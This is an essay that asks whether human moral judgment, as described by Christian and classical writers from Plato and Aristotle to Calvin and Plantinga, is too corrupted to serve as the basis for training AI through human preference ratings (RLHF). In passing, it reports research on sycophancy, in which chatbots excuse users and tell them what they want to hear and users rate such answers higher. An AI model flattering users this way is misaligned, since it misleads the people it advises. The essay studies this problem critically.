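# Corrupted moral judgment and the human evaluation of AI outputs

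## Writing down the good and recognizing it

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots rely heavily on people to judge what the systems produce. People compare two answers and pick the one they think is better, and many such choices shape how the system answers later. This practice assumes that people can recognize good behavior more easily than they can describe it in advance or produce it themselves, which is plausible for many tasks. But an old line of thought, developed most fully by Christian writers on sin and the mind, holds that human moral judgment is biased in the wrong direction from the start, so a person may read the better answer and still prefer the worse one. If those writers are right, the human judgments are themselves flawed, and improving the later stages of training might not correct them.

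A woman is too shy to tell a man that she likes him, so a friend tells him for her. She gets angry and says the friend overstepped. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this story to help people recall a real conflict of their own before discussing it with a chatbot. They wanted conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side. In a less ambiguous version, the woman had asked the friend to keep quiet. The friend describes what happened to an AI, gets two answers, and must say which is better. In one, the AI says that the friend meant well, that shy people sometimes need a push, and that there is nothing to apologize for. In the other, it says that the secret was the woman's to tell and that the friend owes her an apology without a speech about good intentions.

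This scene involves three different jobs. Specification means writing down in advance what counts as good behavior, as rules or as a formula. It works badly here, because "never repeat a secret" forbids telling a doctor about a friend's overdose, and "never repeat a secret unless it helps her" gives the go-between the excuse that a good rule would block. Generation means producing an answer, a plan or an action, such as composing the honest reply from scratch or going to apologize. Evaluation means judging an answer, a plan or an action that someone or something else has produced. To evaluate, the go-between only has to read two paragraphs and pick the better one.

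### How a choice becomes training

Developers use choices like this one to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook account in Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, can be summarized in four steps.

1. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to answer questions and no longer merely continues whatever text it receives.
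2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person marks which is better, often on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training commonly keeps only which answer won.
3. Developers train a second program, the reward model, on a large pile of these choices, until it can take an answer that no person has rated and put a number on how highly people would rate it.
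4. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the last step, the reward model stands in for the raters, so no person needs to read the answers. The model carries over whatever the raters consistently got right or wrong. Lambert points out that the answer a rater chooses may be merely the less bad of two poor ones. A rater who picks the excusing answer also doesn't have to give a reason, so nobody can examine the reason and reject it.

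It also matters who chooses the better answer. Developers buy many of their comparisons from firms that employ professional raters, who have no stake in the go-between's friendship. But chatbots also show users pairs of answers, or a thumbs-up button, and then the go-between may well be the judge. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman with the inspiration, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a question should also rate the answers. The worry is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

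### Cheaper or more reliable

RLHF makes sense only if choosing between outputs is easier than writing them. Lambert calls choosing far easier, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made this difference in difficulty an explicit premise of their research program in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In the rest of this discussion, "the evaluation assumption" means that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks that matter.

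"Easier" can mean that judging takes less time, labor or ingenuity than producing, which is roughly how Leike and colleagues explain the word. It can also mean that judging is more reliable, so that the same person gets the matter right more often by judging than by producing something. People switch between these meanings without noticing, because in many familiar tasks both are true. Checking a filled-in crossword, for example, is both quicker and less prone to error than solving it.

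The go-between's case shows that a judgment can be easy to make and still be unreliable. Choosing the excusing answer takes ten seconds, which is certainly less work than composing a decent reply, but the choice is wrong. The objection from corrupted judgment concerns only reliability. Someone who presses it can grant that judging takes little time or effort, and even that it is the only affordable way to train a large system.

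### The argument and its critics

In premises, the objection runs as follows.

1. Human moral judgment is distorted: it errs in a consistent direction because of desire, interest, habit or upbringing.
2. The distortion affects how people recognize good behavior, as well as how they describe it.
3. The training and oversight of AI systems rest on people recognizing good behavior.
4. So the training and oversight of AI systems inherit the distortion.

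Two very different critics reject the claim that moral judgment is distorted. One agrees that people make many mistakes but sees no common direction in them. Lambert offers a similar rule of thumb, that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", so it takes work to clean but gives a dependable signal afterwards. But Lambert also warns that raters pass biases on to models, including a preference for long answers and for agreement with their own views. The rule is probably best read as a comparison with AI-generated ratings, which Lambert describes as low in noise and high in bias, and it is weak evidence that human raters have no bias at all.

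The other critic denies that there is a standard from which judgment could be distorted. If "better" just means "preferred", the go-between who prefers the excusing answer cannot be mistaken. A critic who gives up the standard defeats the premise that human raters are corrupted, but can't claim that they are reliable either. Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems* that mathematical results about when majorities get things right assume an objectively correct alternative. The reliability reading of the evaluation assumption needs one too.

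A familiar objection to the second premise, that recognition suffers too, is that people often know better than they act. Gossips can usually tell you that discretion is a virtue, and the go-between may wince at the second answer precisely because it is right. On this view, the damage is to the will, and moral perception stays more or less intact. RLHF would then be a clever way around human weakness, since it relies on people's judgments rather than their conduct. Theologians who write about the noetic effects of sin, meaning the damage that sin does to thinking and knowing, take the opposite view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sin in Christian Thought* (2021) quotes the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, for whom sin keeps a person from seeing "what is worth loving". The argument depends most on the second premise, because without it a person could take a very bleak view of human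 conduct and still trust human raters.

The most plausible of the three positions may be the one in between, that recognition fails mainly where the judge has something to lose. The go-between would then misjudge this quarrel, while a stranger reading the same two answers would choose correctly. The premise would be true of users who rate answers about their own lives, but much less true of professional raters, at least on questions that do not involve what the raters themselves want or were brought up to excuse.

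Critics of the third premise say that training no longer depends as heavily on human verdicts. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. Elsewhere, AI models do much of the rating. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model decides which of two answers fits a principle better. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs about a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. These changes limit the argument, but less than they seem to. Automatic checks work best where moral judgment mattered least. People still write the principles, which is specification, and still decide whether the finished system behaves well enough to release. If their judgment is skewed, it now affects the system at fewer points, but more strongly at each.

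One can also accept all three premises and resist the conclusion that a system "inherits" the distortions in the verdicts it receives. The system could still end up fine if the distortions cancelled out or somebody corrected them along the way. Whether that can happen depends on what kind of error the judges make.

### Unskilled judges and corrupted ones

People can judge badly because they lack skill. Most people would guess if asked whether a drug dose is safe for a child with kidney disease. The obvious remedy, in principle, is to give them the facts, more time or a knowledgeable assistant. Leike and colleagues have such judges in mind when they propose that AI systems help people evaluate work too complex for them to assess alone.

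The go-between already knows everything relevant to the quarrel, and a ten-year-old could do the reasoning. The difficulty is that one answer requires an apology and the other requires nothing. Judgment is corrupted when desire, interest, habit or upbringing, rather than a lack of information or skill, makes it err in a consistent direction. More information may not help, since an inventive person can use it to build a better excuse.

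One rough way to tell the two apart is to swap the roles. Suppose the shy friend had blurted out the go-between's secret. A judge who merely lacked skill would be as lost as before. A judge with a stake would suddenly find the matter clear, and find the other way. (The test misses corruption by upbringing, where a person has learned to excuse the act no matter who does it.)

Experiments give some reason to think that the pull is real. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated excusing answers higher in quality than critical ones. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that users rated the chatbot that best kept to the truth under pressure as less respectful and less satisfying, though the low satisfaction ratings might reflect users' dislike of a blunt manner as much as any moral failing.

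### What eleven judges can and cannot fix

Developers train chatbots on many people's verdicts. Pooling those verdicts reduces random error but not systematic error. Random errors differ from judge to judge and tend to cancel out, while systematic errors lean the same way across judges or cases.

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the arithmetic of majority voting in 1785. His theorem, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, covers votes between two options and makes simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. Suppose 11 judges vote independently on which of two answers is better. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time, but if each is right 30% of the time, the majority is right about 8% of the time.

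Adding two judges to a panel can change the result only if the panel was split by a single vote. In that case, two correct judges can reverse a wrong decision, and two mistaken judges can reverse a right one. When each judge is right 70% of the time, corrections outnumber new errors by seven to three. When each is right 30% of the time, the ratio flips and every added pair makes the panel worse, so a single judge does better than any larger panel. With 101 judges, the more accurate group errs less than once in 10,000 votes, and the less accurate group is right about as rarely.

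Real judges are presumably right about some things, which makes the problem harder to spot. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the flattering answer is wrong. A single judge then scores 62% overall, and a panel of 11 scores about 75%. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that pooling had worked, even though accuracy on the flattering questions had dropped from 30% to 8%.

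Bias does not always do this much harm. If self-interest lowers judges' accuracy on some question from 90% to 60%, a majority vote of 11 of them will still be right about three times in four. Majority voting can compensate for a bias as long as the typical judge is right more than half the time. Averaging scores compensates less well. If raters score excusing answers half a point too high on average, a million ratings will give a very precise average that is still half a point too high.

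All of these figures assume that the judges err independently, but people who share a culture and a set of instructions do not. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the competence and the independence of voters are in fundamental tension. One possible reason is that shared evidence and training make judges more accurate but also make their votes more alike. In the extreme case, 11 judges who always agree are exactly as accurate as one. For corrupted judges, that would mean an accuracy of 30% instead of 8%, but adding more judges from the same pool would not raise it further.

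Judges with different biases might correct for one another. A panel of half go-betweens and half people whose friends had given away their secrets could judge tolerably well, since the two groups would err in opposite directions. This remedy requires judges with opposing interests, and writers who hold that all human beings share the same fault doubt that such judges exist for the questions that matter most to them.

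## Corrupted judgment in Plato, Aristotle, Scripture, Aquinas and Calvin

Philosophers and theologians argued for centuries about whether a person whose judgment has gone wrong can still recognize the good when someone else points to it. Plato raised a version of this problem that applies even when the judge isn't corrupt. In his *Meno* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Meno, a young man who has made many fine speeches about virtue, finds under Socrates' questioning that he can't say what virtue is. Socrates says that he doesn't know either and proposes that they look for it together. Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing at all what it is and, harder still, how Socrates would know that he had found it even if he happened to hit on it.

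Socrates restates Meno's questions as a dilemma in which nobody can inquire into what he knows, because he already knows it, or into what he doesn't know, because he can't tell what to look for. This version is neater, but it leaves out Meno's question about how he would recognize the answer if he found it. That question matters most to anyone who has to judge somebody else's answer.

Socrates replies that the soul knew the answers before birth and can recollect them. To show this, he questions one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, which gives a square with four times the area. He tries three, which is still too much, and then admits that he has no idea. Socrates draws diagonals, and the boy agrees that a square built on a diagonal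 has the right area.

Socrates's questions guide the boy through much of the reasoning. Still, this is a fair example of evaluation succeeding where generation failed, and one can accept it without believing in recollection. The boy could test an answer by counting squares, even though he couldn't find one that way. He also had no reason to want the side to be four feet.

Plato does discuss desire in *Protagoras*, where Socrates argues that people who choose a worse course for the sake of pleasure have measured badly. Near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, as near objects do, so the error has a consistent direction, but an art of measurement would correct it. On this view, the go-between who prefers the excusing answer lacks a skill, much as a person who can't work out a drug dose does.

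### Aristotle on vice

Aristotle thought that desire damages moral judgment. In book VI of his ethics, which Peped's *ORIGINAL TEXT Nicomachean Ethics* (2008) reproduces in full, he observes that pleasure and pain upset judgments about what to do, but not the judgment that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. Judgments about what to do start from an aim, and a person corrupted by pleasure or pain no longer sees the right aim.

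Aristotle describes practical reasoning as starting from something like "since the best thing is such and such" and then working out the means. Cleverness is the ability to find means to any aim, and bad people can have plenty of it. A swindler can plan a fraud without making any error in logic. But according to Aristotle in the Internet Classics Archive's *Nicomachean Ethics*, the opening premise is "not evident except to the good man", because wickedness deceives people about the starting points of action.

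Aristotle has a separate name for the ability to evaluate. Practical wisdom is the ability to determine what should be done, while what his translator calls "understanding" is only the ability to judge what someone else says about practical matters, which is very nearly a rater's job. Aristotle remarks that we credit the same people with both, though he doesn't quite rule out that a bad person could have understanding without practical wisdom, as a poor cook can have a good palate.

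Aristotle gives his reasons for pessimism in book III of the Nicomachean Ethics. He observes that sick and healthy people differ in what they find bitter, sweet, hot or heavy, and that the healthy perceive these things correctly. In the same way, he writes, the good person sees the truth in each class of things and is "the norm and measure of them" (Internet Classics Archive text).

But if only good people see what is good, others may struggle to find a good person to ask. Aristotle imagines someone suggesting that people without wisdom could obey those who have it, as we obey doctors without learning medicine. Patients can usually tell whether they feel better, but a person with bad aims would mistake an adviser who served those aims for a wise one. This raises Meno's question again, because he could meet the good man and not know it. Aristotle's advice to heed the opinions of older and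 more experienced people helps a little, since age is easy to recognize.

Some people who behave badly are only weak-willed, or "incontinent" in the old translations. In book VII, also in the Peped text, Aristotle explains that such a person has the general rule but isn't using the particular fact that falls under it. He believes he shouldn't eat sweets, but when he craves the one in front of him, he acts on the thought that sweet things are pleasant and this is one. Aristotle compares him to a man asleep or drunk, who gets his knowledge back later and is sorry. The vicious person isn't sorry, because "vice is unconscious of itself". So a weak-willed judge would fail to recognize the good only when appetite interfered, while a vicious one would fail consistently and with confidence.

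Aristotle holds that people acquire vices by repeating bad acts and are partly responsible for those vices. Some people avoid acquiring them, so there are at least a few sound judges.

### The biblical evidence

Christian writers mostly gave up that last assumption. On the traditional view, sin damages the mind of every ordinary person, and this damage is called the noetic effects of sin (from *nous*, Greek for "mind"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism associated with Calvin, particularly stresses damage to the intellect as well as the will. The damage affects people's knowledge of God, their grasp of moral demands, their emotions and their imagination. Alvin Plantinga and Merold Westphal have developed this theme in modern philosophy. The phrase is much more recent than the Bible, which describes the damage in ways that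 do not obviously fit together.

Several biblical passages suggest that people have lost the ability to tell good from evil. In Isaiah 5:20 the prophet pronounces woe on those who call evil good and good evil, and who put bitter for sweet. This resembles Aristotle's example of the sick man, but people can call evil good while still seeing that it is evil. Three verses later Isaiah condemns those who acquit the guilty for a bribe, and a bribed judge may know that the defendant is guilty.

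John 3:19 is ambiguous in a similar way. John writes that people loved darkness rather than light because their deeds were evil. He adds in the next verse that evildoers avoid the light for fear of exposure, and someone who fears exposure must have some suspicion of what it would reveal. Such a person is unwilling to look rather than unable to see, but their judgments may be no better than those of someone who cannot see.

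Paul comes closest to describing a ruined faculty of judgment. In Romans 1:28 he writes that since people did not see fit to keep God in their knowledge, God gave them up to an unfit mind. Paul is punning on the Greek verb *dokimazein* ("see fit"), which means to test something and approve it, and the adjective *adokimos* ("unfit"), which means having failed the test. A mind that fails a test may still be able to test other things. But in Romans 12:2 Paul tells his readers to renew their minds so that they can *dokimazein* the will of God, which suggests that he thought an unrenewed mind does this badly.

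Yet four verses after the unfit mind, in Romans 1:32, the same people know God's decree that those who do such things deserve death. They do them anyway, and they approve of others who do. Perhaps we can reconcile the verses by separating knowing from approving. These people could still state the rule while approving of the wrong things. If so, collecting approvals would be an unreliable way to find out what is good.

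Paul then turns to the moralist, arguing in Romans 2:1 that whoever judges another condemns himself, because he does the same things. Paul can use the moralist's verdict as evidence against him only if that verdict is sound. In 2:14-15 he adds that Gentiles, who never received the law of Moses, sometimes do what it requires and so show that its work is written on their hearts. How much this proves depends on which Gentiles he means. Some commentators take them to be converts to Christianity, in which case the verse is about people whom grace has already changed. Calvin and much of the natural-law tradition take them to be people in general.

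### Nathan and David

King David shows both conditions. In 2 Samuel 11 he sleeps with Bathsheba, the wife of the soldier Uriah, and when she becomes pregnant he arranges for Uriah to die in battle. He then tells his general not to be troubled, since the sword kills one man as well as another. By the time anyone confronts David, the child has been born, so he has had most of a year to reconsider.

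In the next chapter, the prophet Nathan tells David a story. A rich man with large flocks has a visitor to feed but doesn't want to kill one of his own animals, so he takes the only lamb of a poor neighbor, who had raised it alongside his children and let it drink from his cup. David is furious and declares that the man deserves to die and must repay the lamb four times over. Nathan tells him, "Thou art the man," and David admits that he has sinned.

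David understood theft well. He even got the penalty right, since Exodus 22:1 requires fourfold repayment from a man who steals a sheep and slaughters it. If anything he was too severe, because the law there does not demand death. He also knew enough about his own case to judge it, but he had excused himself for a worse wrong than the one he recognized in a stranger.

To get an honest verdict, Nathan had to change the facts enough that David wouldn't recognize himself in the story, which contains a theft but no murder. This limits the method, because the verdict applies to Uriah's death only once Nathan draws the connection and David accepts it. A more stubborn king could have rejected the connection, answering that soldiers die in wars and that Uriah's death had nothing to do with a stolen lamb.

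### Aquinas on what passion and custom can erase

Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, divided moral thinking into parts that make it easier to say where David went wrong. In the *Summa Theologiae* (I, q. 79, aa. 12–13), he distinguishes *synderesis* from conscience. Synderesis is a natural and permanent grasp of the first moral principles. Conscience, in his usage, is the act of applying what one knows to something one has done or might do.

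1. One must not do evil. (Synderesis supplies this.)
2. Betraying a confidence is evil, and telling him her secret betrayed one. (Reason has to work this out.)
3. So I did something evil. (Conscience draws this conclusion.)

According to Aquinas, synderesis does not err, but the reasoning that applies its principles to a particular act can. If the go-between decides that telling the secret was a kindness, the go-between will conclude in conscience, by a valid argument, that telling it was not wrong.

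Later in the *Summa* (I-II, question 94, article 6), Aquinas asks whether anything can blot the natural law out of the human heart. He answers that nothing can blot out its most general precepts as such, although desire or some other passion can stop a person from applying them to a particular act. But bad arguments and corrupt customs and habits can entirely erase the secondary precepts, which are more detailed conclusions that follow closely from the general ones.

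Aquinas's example is theft. In article 4 he says, citing Julius Caesar, that the ancient Germans did not consider it wrong. Caesar says only that they saw no disgrace in robbery *outside their own borders* (*The Gallic War* 6.23). That arguably makes them a better example of corrupted judgment than Aquinas realized, because people who raid their neighbors and presumably object to robbery at home still have the idea of theft but limit it to suit themselves.

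Custom is a worse problem than passion for anyone who relies on human judges. Passions subside, and bystanders usually don't share them, but a whole people can share a custom for centuries. Asking more Germans would therefore not have corrected the error. The moral knowledge that survives in such a people is also very general. "Do good and avoid evil" can't decide between two pieces of advice, because the supporters of each will say that theirs is the good one.

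Aquinas is more hopeful than Aristotle in one respect. He holds in II-II, question 45, article 2, that people can judge rightly about chastity in two ways. A chaste person judges by a kind of affinity with the virtue, while someone who has learned moral science can judge rightly by reasoning. Study might therefore let a person judge well without being especially good, at least while the relevant passion is quiet.

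### Calvin's argument, section by section

John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, accepted much of this but drew a darker conclusion. He argues for it in the *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, book 2, chapter 2, sections 22 to 25, which appear in Monergism's *Man Has Now Been Deprived of Freedom of Choice*.

In section 22, Calvin grants that people are not completely blind about how to live, since Paul says that Gentiles have the law on their hearts. But he says the purpose of this knowledge is to leave them without an excuse. Conscience distinguishes just from unjust well enough that nobody can plead ignorance. A person who does wrong tries to avoid its judgment, but sometimes has to face it against his will. Calvin therefore rejects the view he finds in *Protagoras*, that people do wrong only because they don't know better.

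In section 23 Calvin turns to Themistius, a fourth-century commentator on Aristotle, who taught that the intellect is very rarely wrong about a general definition but goes wrong when it applies the principle to particular cases. Calvin explains that everyone will agree murder is evil, but a man plotting to kill an enemy thinks of it as good. Similarly, an adulterer condemns adultery but flatters himself about his own. Calvin writes of such a man, "When he comes to a particular case, he forgets the general principle."

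Both examples are about the sinner's own conduct. Calvin doesn't claim that the adulterer would judge other adulterers leniently, and a passage he recommends here, from Augustine's exposition of Psalm 57 (58 in most English Bibles), suggests the opposite. Augustine asks who taught the wrongdoer to object when another man approaches his wife or steals his goods. The mistake seems to come from the desire involved, and particular cases are dangerous because that is where desires affect judgment.

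Calvin also thinks that some people do wrong without misjudging what is right. They see and approve the better course but follow the worse, as Medea says of herself in a line of Ovid's that he quotes. He then restates Aristotle's contrast between the weak-willed person, who repents once the passion has passed, and the person who persists.

In Section 24, according to the summaries in Reformed Forum's *Book 2, Chapter 2, Sections 21-27*, Calvin says Themistius was mistaken to think that the intellect so seldom errs about general principles. Calvin argues that people can know enough to have no excuse without knowing enough to find the truth. He tests human reason against the Ten Commandments and finds that it fails almost completely on those about the worship of God. It does better on those about other people, because civil society depends on them, but even there he thinks people get whole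 rules wrong. They consider it honorable to throw off an unjust ruler and servile to endure one, and philosophers do not count revenge as a vice. He also says that nobody, unaided, treats as a fault the evil desires that merely "gently tickle the mind".

Many readers will side with common opinion against Calvin on unjust rulers. (Near the end of the *Institutes* he himself says that certain magistrates have a duty to resist tyrannical kings.) The disagreement exposes a weakness in this part of the argument. When a man excuses his own adultery, other people can see it, and he may later see it himself. But when nearly everyone gets a rule wrong, showing the error requires a standard outside common opinion. Calvin's standard is scripture. A reader who doesn't accept it can still believe that some widely shared moral views are corrupt, but will need another way to identify them.

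In section 25, Calvin rejects the opposite exaggeration, that every sin involves deliberate malice. He writes that people often fall despite good intentions because so many things deceive their reason. Only the Holy Spirit can correct this, and not once and for all. Calvin points out that David, already a believer, asks for understanding over and over in Psalm 119. Calvin therefore can't point to people whose judgment is fully repaired, whereas Aristotle could at least refer people to the good man's judgment.

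### Stating a rule and recognizing a case

People who train AI systems on human choices assume that good behavior is easier to recognize than to write down. If Themistius was right, the opposite may be true when the judge wants something, and a person may state a rule more reliably than he recognizes an instance of it. A month before the quarrel, the go-between would probably have said that one may not pass on a secret that a friend has asked one to keep. Afterwards, with two replies on the screen, the reply that excuses doing so looks wise. In the same exposition of the psalm, Augustine gives a similar reason why God gave a written law to people who already had it in their hearts. They had deserted their own hearts, and the writing put the law back in front of them.

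However, some of this reliability comes only from how words are defined. "Murder is evil" is a safe rule because "murder" already means wrongful killing. The plotter can agree with it because he thinks his plan is just. "Adultery is wrong" is a better test, because whether somebody is married is usually a matter of record. Aristotle also points out that correct words prove little. People in the grip of passion can talk sense in the way that a drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles or an actor can speak his lines.

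David immediately recognized the wrong without a rule when he thought someone else had done it. A general rule probably helps, as the story of the stranger's lamb did, because the judge has nothing to gain from getting it wrong. If so, the case for trusting rules over verdicts is strong when people judge their own quarrels but much weaker when they judge other people's. It is weaker still where custom has corrupted judgment, since Caesar's Germans, for example, would have written a bad rule about raids across the border and applied it consistently.

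## Modern accounts of how far the damage reaches, from Kierkegaard to writing on AI

Calvin and Aquinas thought that sin had left people some ability to recognize the good. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard considered what would follow if it had left them none. His *Philosophical Fragments* (1844) returns to Meno's question of how anyone could recognize the truth on finding it. Socrates had replied that the truth is already within us, so a teacher only has to draw it out. Kierkegaard instead supposes that the learner doesn't have the truth, even as something forgotten. A teacher who asked questions would then find nothing to draw out. Stating the truth would not help either, because the learner also lacks what Kierkegaard calls "the condition", which Evans (2026), in *Kierkegaard's Philosophical Fragments*, explains as the ability to recognize the truth.

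According to Kierkegaard, no human teacher can supply the condition, because all teaching relies on the pupil's already having it. Supplying it would mean remaking the person, which only God can do. Kierkegaard also argues that the learner must have lost the condition through his own fault, since God would not have taken it away and nobody loses something so essential by accident. He calls this state sin. The learner can't recover just by deciding to, and Evans points to Kierkegaard's comparison, taken from Aristotle, with a man who has power over a stone only until he throws it.

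If the go-between were in this state, the usual kinds of help would all fail, because a clearer explanation, a second opinion and an AI that pointed out the excuse are all forms of teaching. Evaluation would still be quicker than generation but no more reliable, and nobody could find out what good behavior is by showing it to people and asking them to judge it.

Kierkegaard doesn't go that far. He is writing about the truth that leads to eternal life, and doesn't argue that people are unable to tell whether they owe a friend an apology. He also published the book under the name of an invented author, Johannes Climacus, who doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis. The book allows one exception, which is that a learner prompted by a teacher can discover that he is in error. A go-between who discovered this about himself could decline to rate the two answers, but still wouldn't know which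 was better or whom to ask instead.

### Damage that varies with the subject

Other writers on the noetic effects of sin think that the damage is worse in some subjects than in others. Moroney (1999), in *How Sin Affects Scholarship*, compares two influential versions. Abraham Kuyper, a theologian who became prime minister of the Netherlands, held that God's "common grace" protects observation and logic. Christians and non-Christians could therefore agree about mathematics, but he expected them to disagree about philosophy, history and the rest of the humanities. (Cornelius Van Til, a later theologian, did not exempt even arithmetic, and thought that only a Christian school could teach it.)

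The Swiss theologian Emil Brunner thought that sin distorts thinking about a subject more the closer that subject comes to a person's relation to God. In his view, sin doesn't disturb formal logic at all and hardly disturbs mathematics and natural science. It does more harm in law and history, more again in ethics, and most in theology.

Moroney prefers Brunner's rings to Kuyper's two camps but finds an unstated premise in Brunner's argument. Brunner infers that if sin distorts a subject, Christians and non-Christians will disagree about it. That follows only if Christians think more clearly, and Moroney observes that Paul spent much of his correspondence correcting believers' mistakes. Raters who share a distortion will also agree with each other, and their ratings won't reveal it, so a developer can easily make the same mistake by taking disagreement among raters as the sign of a hard question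 and agreement as the sign of an easy one.

The American philosopher Merold Westphal proposed a "Law of Inverse Rationality", which holds that our ability to think without distortion from sinful desire is "inversely proportional to the existential import of the subject matter" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Nobody can measure either quantity, so the proportion is probably a figure of speech. It is also unclear whom the subject must matter to. If the law concerns subjects that matter to human beings in general, it is close to Brunner's rings, and a stranger will judge the go-between's quarrel about as badly as the go-between does. If it concerns subjects that matter to the person judging, the stranger may judge the quarrel well. The second reading is more useful to developers because it gives them a reason to keep people from rating their own cases.

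Westphal blames only some errors on desire. Putt, in *The Benefit of the Doubt*, describes two grounds for doubt in Westphal's work. The first is finitude, meaning that people see things from a limited place in history and culture. The second is suspicion, because people also bend what they know to suit hidden motives. Only the second is corruption in the sense used here, though a rater could easily suffer from both.

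### Knowing what is good and approving of something else

Alvin Plantinga holds that sin damages knowledge of value as well as of fact. But in *The Nature of Sin*, part of his book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he adds that the disorder may lie primarily in the affections. On this view, sin damages people's knowledge of what is right without destroying it. They still know what is right "at some level" but are drawn to something else.

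Plantinga considers the objection that nobody can coherently say "I love what is evil", because the word "evil" already expresses disapproval. He replies that speakers usually use such words both to attribute a property to a thing and to express an attitude toward it, but they can do one without the other. When Milton's Satan says, "Evil, be thou my good," he means that he approves of what he recognizes as evil.

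A developer who asks which answer is better wants to know which one has that property. The go-between may instead express an attitude, and the developer sees the same click either way. If Plantinga is right, some bad ratings come from people who could have given good ones if the developer had asked a different question. Plantinga says he often wants to do wrong but much less often wants to *want* to, so a developer might ask which answer the go-between would like to be the sort of person to prefer.

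This may not help. Plantinga offers several descriptions of what happens when he does wrong and doesn't settle on one. He may see, in a muffled way, that the act is wrong, or he may fail to see it because he wants to do it and so doesn't pay attention. In the second case, the go-between could answer the new question as carelessly as the old one.

### Three things to judge

In Moroney's own model, the amount of distortion depends on both the subject and the person studying it. He expects the least distortion in thinking about impersonal nature, more in thinking about human beings, and the most in thinking about God. A psychologist should therefore reason best about how pigeons learn, less well about how to define mental health, and worst about the purpose of worship. But Moroney thinks the person usually makes more difference than the subject. The personal factors he lists are spiritual condition,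 the communities the person belongs to, and individual differences.

To show how individuals differ, Moroney imagines several biblical scholars who are having affairs. One reinterprets the Bible so that it doesn't condemn him. Another admits that it condemns him but no longer accepts its authority, and a third avoids studying the matter. Moroney concludes that nobody can predict accurately how sin will distort thinking in a particular case. Even if he is right, all three scholars reach a position that lets them continue their affairs. If they were rating answers about adultery and a developer kept only their choices, they could all choose the same answer for very different mistaken reasons, and the data wouldn't show the difference.

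None of these writers had AI in mind, but one can apply their principles to three things a chatbot might produce: a restaurant bill divided among friends, advice to the go-between, and a description of a good society.

| | Dividing a bill | Advice about a quarrel | A vision of a good society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunner | Raters judge well | Raters judge badly, since this is ethics | Raters judge laws somewhat better than quarrels, and religious ideals worse |
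| Westphal (if import means import for the judge) | Raters judge well unless they are paying | Strangers judge better than the parties do | Almost everyone judges badly, having something to gain or lose |
| Plantinga | Raters judge well | Raters half-know the right answer but may prefer the other | Envy leads raters to favor arrangements that put them ahead |
| Moroney | Raters usually judge well | It depends on the rater's character and circle | It depends on the rater's character and community |

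The main disagreement is about how much a disinterested rater helps. Moroney's model is probably the most realistic of the four but the hardest to test, because almost any pattern of ratings would fit it.

Rachel Sophia Baard, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, disputes the common Christian view that pride is the root of sin. She argues that women typically fail by negating themselves rather than elevating themselves, and that calls for humility make this worse. A proud go-between would be expected to err toward self-excuse, but a self-negating one might choose the answer that demands an apology even when none is due. If Baard is right, some of the errors in a mixed group of raters will cancel out.

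### Niebuhr's case for checks

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr worried more about groups than about individuals. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) he argued that in social situations reason always serves self-interest to some degree. An individual can sometimes put another person's interests first, but nations and classes hardly ever do, and privileged groups tend to believe that what benefits them benefits everyone. Brunner put law and the state further from the center than ethics, but on Niebuhr's view people may be worse at judging what makes a society good than at judging a quarrel, because a go-between in a quarrel at least knows there is another side, while a comfortable class can go for generations without hearing one.

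Niebuhr thought people should keep judging, but under institutions that set one interest against another, since nobody is disinterested enough to rule unchecked. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), he says that people's capacity for justice makes democracy possible and that their inclination to injustice makes it necessary. The children of darkness are cynics who understand the power of self-interest and serve it, while the children of light mean well but underestimate it, including in themselves.

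Such checks don't require anyone to be especially good. A landlord has every reason to notice what is self-serving in a tenants' proposal, and the tenants will do the same with the landlord's. A developer could apply this principle by having people on opposite sides of a question rate the same answers and challenge each other's ratings. This works less well when those who lose from an arrangement can't take part, such as future generations or animals. On those questions, landlords and tenants may share an interest and find nothing to challenge.

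### Whether a damaged mind can know that it is damaged

Using one's mind to conclude that one's mind is unreliable poses an obvious difficulty. The philosopher George Mavrodes, whom Moroney quotes at length, says that the noetic effects of sin come readily to mind when he thinks about other people's absurd theories, but that he doesn't know how to apply the idea to his own. To find the warped parts of his own thinking, he would need a faculty that sin hadn't touched and a way to recognize it. Otherwise his thinking about the damage is as likely to be warped as his thinking about anything else.

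Jonathan Rutledge, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, goes further. He argues that no strong doctrine of the Fall can undermine a person's trust in their own thinking, because the argument that it can is self-defeating. The reason seems to be roughly that someone who accepts the doctrine through their own reasoning, and then learns from it not to rely on that reasoning, has lost the grounds for accepting it.

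Moroney replies to Mavrodes that people can find at least some of their distortions by being self-critical and by listening to others, especially those whose experience differs from theirs. This is sound advice for faults that vary from person to person, but it is much weaker against a fault that everybody shares, because the critics have it too.

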